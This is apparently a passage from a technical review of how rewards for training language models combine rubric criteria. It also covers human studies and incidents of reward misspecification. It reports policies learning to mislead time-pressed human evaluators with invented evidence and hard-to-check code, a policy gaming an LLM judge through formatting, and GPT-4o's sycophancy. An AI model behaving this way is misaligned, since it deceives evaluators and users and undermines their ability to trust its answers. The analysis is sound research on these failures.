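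The same transformation limits the gain from continuing to raise one score. If an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the raw score multiplies its odds by about 10, while the transformed score multiplies them by about 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell two such answers apart reliably, so the raw score can produce large shifts based on little more than noise.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, using one reward model for each property. They counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median score on both. Optimizing the transformed sum produced more wins than optimizing the best weighted sum they found, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n selection with up to 191 answers. It also produced more balanced answers, whereas the plain sum often produced answers that scored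 high on one property and low on the other.

The transformed sum won even when the policy had moved very little from its starting point. Wang and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to the logical AND, because a policy so close to its start has had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models. The advantage grew with more optimization, but at that stage flattening high scores also helps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A larger reward model judged the wins, but it had learned from the same human preferences as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

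The method assumes that the judgements are independent. If an answer has a 0.5 chance of being good on each of two properties, the formula always gives a 0.25 chance of it being good on both, but the actual chance could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the judgements are related.

### Discounting a criterion when its prerequisite fails

GEAR, a method from Lv and colleagues, builds the dependencies between rubric criteria into the reward. Before training, a language model marks which criteria depend on which others. If a criterion's prerequisite fails, the criterion keeps only a fraction λ of its credit. By default, λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the prerequisite determines whether the criterion applies at all.

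The judge gives each criterion i a probability pᵢ instead of a yes or no. GEAR then works through the rubric from prerequisites to dependent criteria and calculates

qᵢ = pᵢ × product over prerequisites j of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) · λⱼᵢ).

The reward is the usual weighted sum with qᵢ in place of pᵢ. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.9 that an answer uses evidence and 0.3 that its facts are right. If accurate facts are a strong prerequisite, the credit for using evidence falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.4.

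This formula can only shrink a criterion's contribution, but a designer could still use it to build the reversal in the four-cell confidence table. One criterion would add 0.6 points for confidence only if the answer is right, and another would subtract 0.4 points for confidence only if the answer is wrong. Together with 0.4 points for correctness, these reproduce all four true values. Lv and colleagues didn't test a rubric like this, and it would need a judge that can recognize wrong answers.

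They trained two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, three times with each method, and changed only how the scores were combined. Their strict alternative, hard gating, uses the same prerequisites but gives a criterion no credit if any of them fails. The table gives the results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The three benchmarks cover medicine, writing and law.

| Aggregation | HealthBench | Average of three benchmarks |
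|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 64.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 72.6 |

Hard gating also came last with the other model. The choice of prerequisites matters too, since GEAR with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly less than summing did.

These experiments measure the rubric score on new prompts, and HealthBench's official score is a weighted sum. So the policy trained on the weighted sum got a lower weighted sum on HealthBench than the GEAR policy did. We wouldn't expect this if the sum's only fault were that it measures the wrong thing. One possible explanation is that the training judge, a small model, sometimes credits a criterion by mistake. A failed prerequisite suggests that the credit may be wrong, so discounting that credit would bring the reward closer to the weighted sum an accurate judge would give.

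Human readers also preferred GEAR, choosing its answer in 73% of comparisons that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers appeared to follow the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct.

Lv and colleagues also tried writing each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it, then adding up the scores as usual. This raised the average from 66.4 to 69.9, a gain more than half as large as GEAR's. The reward was still a plain sum, but some of its criteria now contained the interactions, as the product feature "right and confident" does.

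### Gates, bands and constraints

A simpler approach lets only the most important criteria block credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes such a reward for questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and the reward is a weighted sum of both kinds unless the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria, in which case the reward is zero. Under this rule, the medical answer that skips the urgent decision and offers five pieces of general advice would score zero if the rubric marked that decision as essential.

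The gate is less strict than it sounds because it acts on scores that the method has already rescaled within each group of sampled answers. By the published formulas, if every answer fails an essential criterion but some fail it less badly, the best one gets a rescaled score of 0.5. That score counts as partly meeting the criterion, and the gate allows one partly met criterion.

With this reward, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. When training checked only the final answer, the average was between 76.4 and 77.4. The gate's contribution can't be isolated from this comparison, because the new method also added rubrics, score rescaling and a specially trained judge.

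HERO, a method from the 2025 paper *Hybrid Reinforcement*, separates right answers from wrong ones with an automatic correctness check, then rescales a reward model's scores separately for each group. If the two ranges don't overlap, a polished wrong answer can't score higher than a plain right one. Within each range, however, the reward model still determines the order. If it adds points for confidence regardless of correctness, it still ranks a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, the policy has only this ranking to learn from.

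A strict gate on correctness instead gives every wrong answer in those cases the same reward, zero, so GRPO doesn't push the policy towards bluffing or hedging. Only a reward that scores confident wrong answers below hedged ones can push it towards hedging.

In an older paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set a threshold for each reward model and treated training as constrained optimization. Wang and colleagues note that finding the thresholds requires access to the true standard. Such constraints normally apply to a policy's average score, and training enforces them by adjusting the weight on each reward, so at any given moment the policy is still optimizing a weighted sum. This can stop the policy from pushing one reward too far, but it doesn't ensure that any particular answer does well on all of them.

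### Why strict conjunction helped in one study and hurt in another

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, requiring criteria to be met together worked better than summing their scores, but in experiments by Lv and colleagues, hard gating worked worse than summing. Strictness alone can't explain the difference, because gating is the milder rule. If a prerequisite and three criteria that depend on it are each worth one point, an answer that meets only the prerequisite earns one point under gating and none when all four must be met together.

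Errors by the judge are a more likely cause. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. If a group of eight criteria passes only when all eight verdicts are positive, an answer that meets all of them passes 43% of the time. With a sum, the same answer would get about 90% of the credit on average. Gating has a similar weakness, because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it.

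In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge gave a single verdict on each group as a whole, so its mistakes on separate criteria didn't multiply in this way. In the other study, hard gating used separate verdicts from a small judge. When human annotators agreed that both a criterion and its prerequisite were met, hard gating kept only 23% of the criterion's credit, compared with 65% for GEAR. A perfect gate would have kept all of it. Some of the loss may also come from other prerequisites further up the chain.

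Lv and colleagues also varied how strongly GEAR discounts credit when a prerequisite fails. At the highest setting, a failed strong prerequisite leaves 0.2% of the credit and a failed weak one leaves 13%, which is close to a strict gate. The average score was 68.0, below the 72.6 at the default setting but above the sum's 66.4 and hard gating's 64.0. The main remaining difference between this setting and hard gating is that GEAR uses the judge's probabilities, while a hard gate converts them to yes or no. A good part of hard gating's lower score therefore seems to come from treating uncertain verdicts as certain.

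Strict conjunction can also leave GRPO with little training signal, because all the sampled answers to a prompt may get the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all of a rubric's criteria into one group, this happened in 63% to 66% of the sets of eight sampled answers. We would expect that rate if each answer had about a 5% chance of passing. If there were instead four groups, each passing independently with that same chance, the share of sets with identical rewards would fall to about 17%. The single group matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, which fits a weaker training signal.

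Whether this matters depends on what the policy can already do, as Shang and colleagues found in their experiment with two formatting constraints.

The different outcome measures probably explain some of the disagreement too. The physicians' criteria penalize an answer whose decision is hard to find, whereas the rubric score used by Lv and colleagues gives credit for each criterion met, which favors a policy trained on a sum. The measures can't explain all of the disagreement, because grouping also raised rubric coverage slightly in the medical runs, from 32.1 to 33.8, though a difference that small could be chance.

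In these studies, softer rules did at least as well as strict ones. GEAR's partial discounts beat both the sum and hard gating, and partial credit within ProRubric's groups did as well as strict credit. These results give a designer with an imperfect judge little reason to insist on all-or-nothing scoring.

### When the number of criteria met is the standard

All these methods assume that an answer can meet more criteria and still be worse. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, instead assume that an answer meeting more criteria should always rank higher. Under that assumption, an equally weighted sum of accurate verdicts is correct by definition, and the only problem is that the judge's scores may not reproduce that sum.

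They measure each criterion's gain, which is the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average for answers that don't. A judge's scores may differ greatly depending on whether an answer mentions water, but much less depending on whether it chose the right level of care. Mentioning water would then affect the total more, even if the two criteria had equal weights. In their data, the gains averaged 22 on the judge's scale, with a standard deviation of about 9.

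For two answers where the first meets more criteria, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward into three parts:

difference = (average gain × extra criteria met) / K + effect of unequal gains + remaining judge error,

where K is the number of criteria. The effect of unequal gains is positive if the first answer's advantage lies in criteria that the judge scores decisively, and negative if it lies in the others. One judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ranked 99% of pairs correctly when this effect was positive and 86% when it was negative.

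Fan and colleagues tried the obvious repair, using the true labels to rescale every criterion so that all the gains were equal. The share of answer sets that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain means dividing by a small number, which also magnifies the judge's errors on it. Reducing the original scores to yes or no lowered the share to 31.4%. As with hard gating, discarding the judge's uncertainty hurt the ranking. Their own method limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers, and they report that it ranked answers best among the methods they compared.

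These figures measure how well a reward recovers a count, so they don't show whether the count is a good standard. Counting ranks the medical answer with five pieces of general advice above the one with the urgent decision and two pieces of advice, and a method that reversed them would lose accuracy. Fan and colleagues also used their method as a training reward and report the best score among those compared on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that writing was the only subject in which training on a plain sum improved the answers, so counting criteria may be a more reasonable standard there than in medicine.

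## Human studies and incident reports

Language models did nearly all the judging in the experiments so far. Human annotators and users also judge answers, and when short of time they may reward an answer for reading well because they can't check whether it is right.

### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. In a programming task, another policy of the same size wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

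The training rewards were cheaper substitutes for these people's judgments. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and another on comparisons from a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, the policy earned a point if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

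| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

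If correctness didn't change at all, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right one raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. The increase in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in the two rates, and the increase in approved right answers is half the difference. For programming, these rough estimates are 14.4 points and about zero. For reading, they are 8.4 and 1.0 with the chatbot-comparison reward, and 10.8 and −4.8 with the other reward.

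If evaluators had liked polish equally in all answers, it would have helped right answers too. But training changed right and wrong answers in different ways, so this comparison can't replace a crossed-edit test. Wen, Zhong and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' comments, and found that the trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The untrained policy's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set.

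### A disputed setup

For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the training. They found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, which left these models with no basis for rewarding the right answer. The policy received only a short opening section of the passage. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged this section too short to answer the question. In the reruns, trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

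In effect, the policy was training mostly on unanswerable prompts. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. They had also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. With those two changes but shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance rather than falling, so the original decline did not reliably occur even when the passages were shortened.

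A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. The situation they describe could arise, but their claim is narrower than the one in the original paper, which presented the training as a standard pipeline.

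An omitted feature best explains the results of the reading task. The reward left out correctness, and the policy learned to answer correctly once the reward model had the information to judge it. The programming reward omitted the harder tests. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the programming task or the human evaluations. Their corrected reading policy still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing people find those answers. A missing interaction could still affect them.

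*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received an evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase, while four kinds of misleading language became more common on a set of marketplace tasks. One was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Checking each statement separately would not catch paltering, because the false impression comes from which true statements are included. Paltering is therefore a good candidate for a failed conjunction, but the reported rates are averages, so they can't show whether the evaluator favored such language more in bad answers than in good ones.

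### One run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident that happened while Su was training four open language models, each with four mixes of reward, to answer questions and to abstain when a question has no answer. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Around step 400, the share of answers judged correct on SimpleQA, a question set not used in training, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

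On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. About 40 of the 47 answers judged correct lacked the reference. The untrained model's answers contained it 8.0% of the time, so the policy had learned no new facts that this check could detect. Matching words misses correct paraphrases, but it gave similar rates for the other runs without a comparable gap. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

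Su ran the judge on the same answers five more times. The share judged correct averaged 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and at least 95% of the answers got the same verdict every time. The inflated scores therefore did not come from random variation between verdicts.

The answers had gained headings, bullet points, bold type and sections titled "Key context". To test whether these features caused the inflated scores, Su had GPT-4o reformat answers from the other runs without changing their content, then judged them again. Their scores rose by 7 to 13 points, or by 12 to 17 points when GPT-5 did the reformatting.

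Su concludes that the anomalous policy had already reached a peak of the judge's bias, because reformatting did not help it further. The results only partly support this. Reformatting by GPT-5 lowered the policy's SimpleQA score by 1.3 points, but reformatting by GPT-4o raised it by 10.0, about as much as it raised the other models' scores. The test is also incomplete, because a strong language model asked to tidy a wrong answer may insert the right one, and Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer.

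If the judge likes formatting, that is a main effect. It would be an interaction only if formatting also reduced the penalty for a wrong answer. Yes-or-no verdicts will almost always show such a reduction, because right answers that already pass can't gain from formatting, while wrong answers can. As with the change of scale discussed earlier, the judge's underlying preference could still be a plain sum of correctness and format.

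This error is best described as a wrong weight rather than a missing interaction. The designers wanted to reward only correctness, so the true value of formatting was zero in every answer, but the judge gave it a positive weight. Scoring every answer that wasn't fully correct as 0 probably made the error easier to exploit, because once the judge passed a few well-formatted wrong answers, formatting was the only thing that earned a reward in a group of wrong answers.

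Su later switched to a five-line judging prompt and saw no further cases, but didn't report repeating the original run with new random seeds. We can't tell whether the new prompt solved the problem or the first run was a rare event. If one run in 16 goes wrong by chance, it would take 47 runs for the probability of seeing no failures to fall below 5%, and Su doesn't say how many later runs there were.

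### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), within days.

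According to this account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had "looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

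OpenAI observed the sycophancy, good results on its standard tests, and a favorable response from the small group of users who tried the model before release. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. The causes OpenAI gave are its interpretation, since it published no runs that added or removed the changes one at a time.

Changes that are "beneficial individually" can be harmful together without interacting, because their effects on the reward can simply add up. Suppose the primary reward puts a sycophantic answer 1.0 below an honest one, and two changes each add 0.6 in its favor. The sycophantic answer still scores 0.4 lower with either change alone, but it scores 0.2 higher with both. If the starting policy is sycophantic in 10% of its answers, the KL-penalized optimum at β = 0.1 is sycophantic in 0.2% of them with one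 change and 45% with both. OpenAI says that it often tests adjustments independently before combining them, and in this example neither test would have revealed the problem.

OpenAI's explanation concerns the relative influence of different rewards, so a wrong weight fits it best. A missing interaction may also have contributed, since agreeing with a user is good when the user is right and bad when the user is wrong. A thumbs-up from someone who doesn't know whether they are right would reward agreement in both cases. OpenAI's account has no data that would distinguish the two explanations. Testing each reward on four cases, in which the response agrees or disagrees with a user who is right or wrong, could do so.

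### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) added evidence about a more trivial problem. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered at the time accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI checked the reward it had used to train this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't.

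The unintended bonus for creature words is another wrong weight, but its effect on other prompts matters more for designers who plan to fix rewards by adding conditions. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt specified the Nerdy personality, so the reward did contain an interaction between prompt and style. Yet as creature words became more common under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The formula for the ideal optimum predicts no change on prompts where the reward doesn't depend on creature words, but a single network answers both kinds of prompt, and what it learns from one can carry over to the other.

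OpenAI measured this parallel rise during training. It suggests that the habit also spread because answers containing it ended up in the examples used to train later models, and it found many such examples in GPT-5.5's training data. It did not report how much of the spread came from each cause.

### Why HealthBench scores now depend on length

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores adjusted for answer length. OpenAI makes this adjustment because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria that add points, so developers could raise scores by lengthening answers without making them more useful or safer. OpenAI set the size of the adjustment by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity and fitting a straight line to the results. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points on a 100-point scale for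 every 500 characters above that length, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last. The penalty rises to 3.92 points per 500 characters on a harder subset of the questions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, gives adjusted scores on that subset of 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, respectively. Those lengths imply unadjusted scores of about 42 and 39, so the adjustment turns a small lead for KMed-31B into a deficit of 16 points.

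Here the omitted feature is the effort of reading a long answer. OpenAI's remedy adds that effort as one more term in the sum, with the same weight in every answer. But according to the card, longer answers may be better when the additional information is valuable. The remedy misses this interaction, so it penalizes a paragraph that tells a parent when to call an ambulance as much as padding of the same length.

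The straight-line length penalty also becomes implausible for very long answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy trained on the weighted sum averaged 11,700 characters per answer. At that length, the HealthBench penalty is 58 points, far more than the policy's whole score for rubric coverage. The ProRubric policy would also fall below zero, although it did better on the physicians' criteria. OpenAI fitted the line to its own models, whose answers in the table are much shorter, so it may not hold at such lengths. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system, recommends checking the relationship between length and quality with clinicians, testing whether the effect levels off, and exempting references that make an answer easier to verify.

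*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes another medical benchmark, which combines a length adjustment with a gate. An answer with a safety-critical error scores zero at any length, and only the remaining answers gain points for being short or lose points for being long. Under a purely additive adjustment, a short, dangerous answer would get the same bonus for brevity as a short, safe one.
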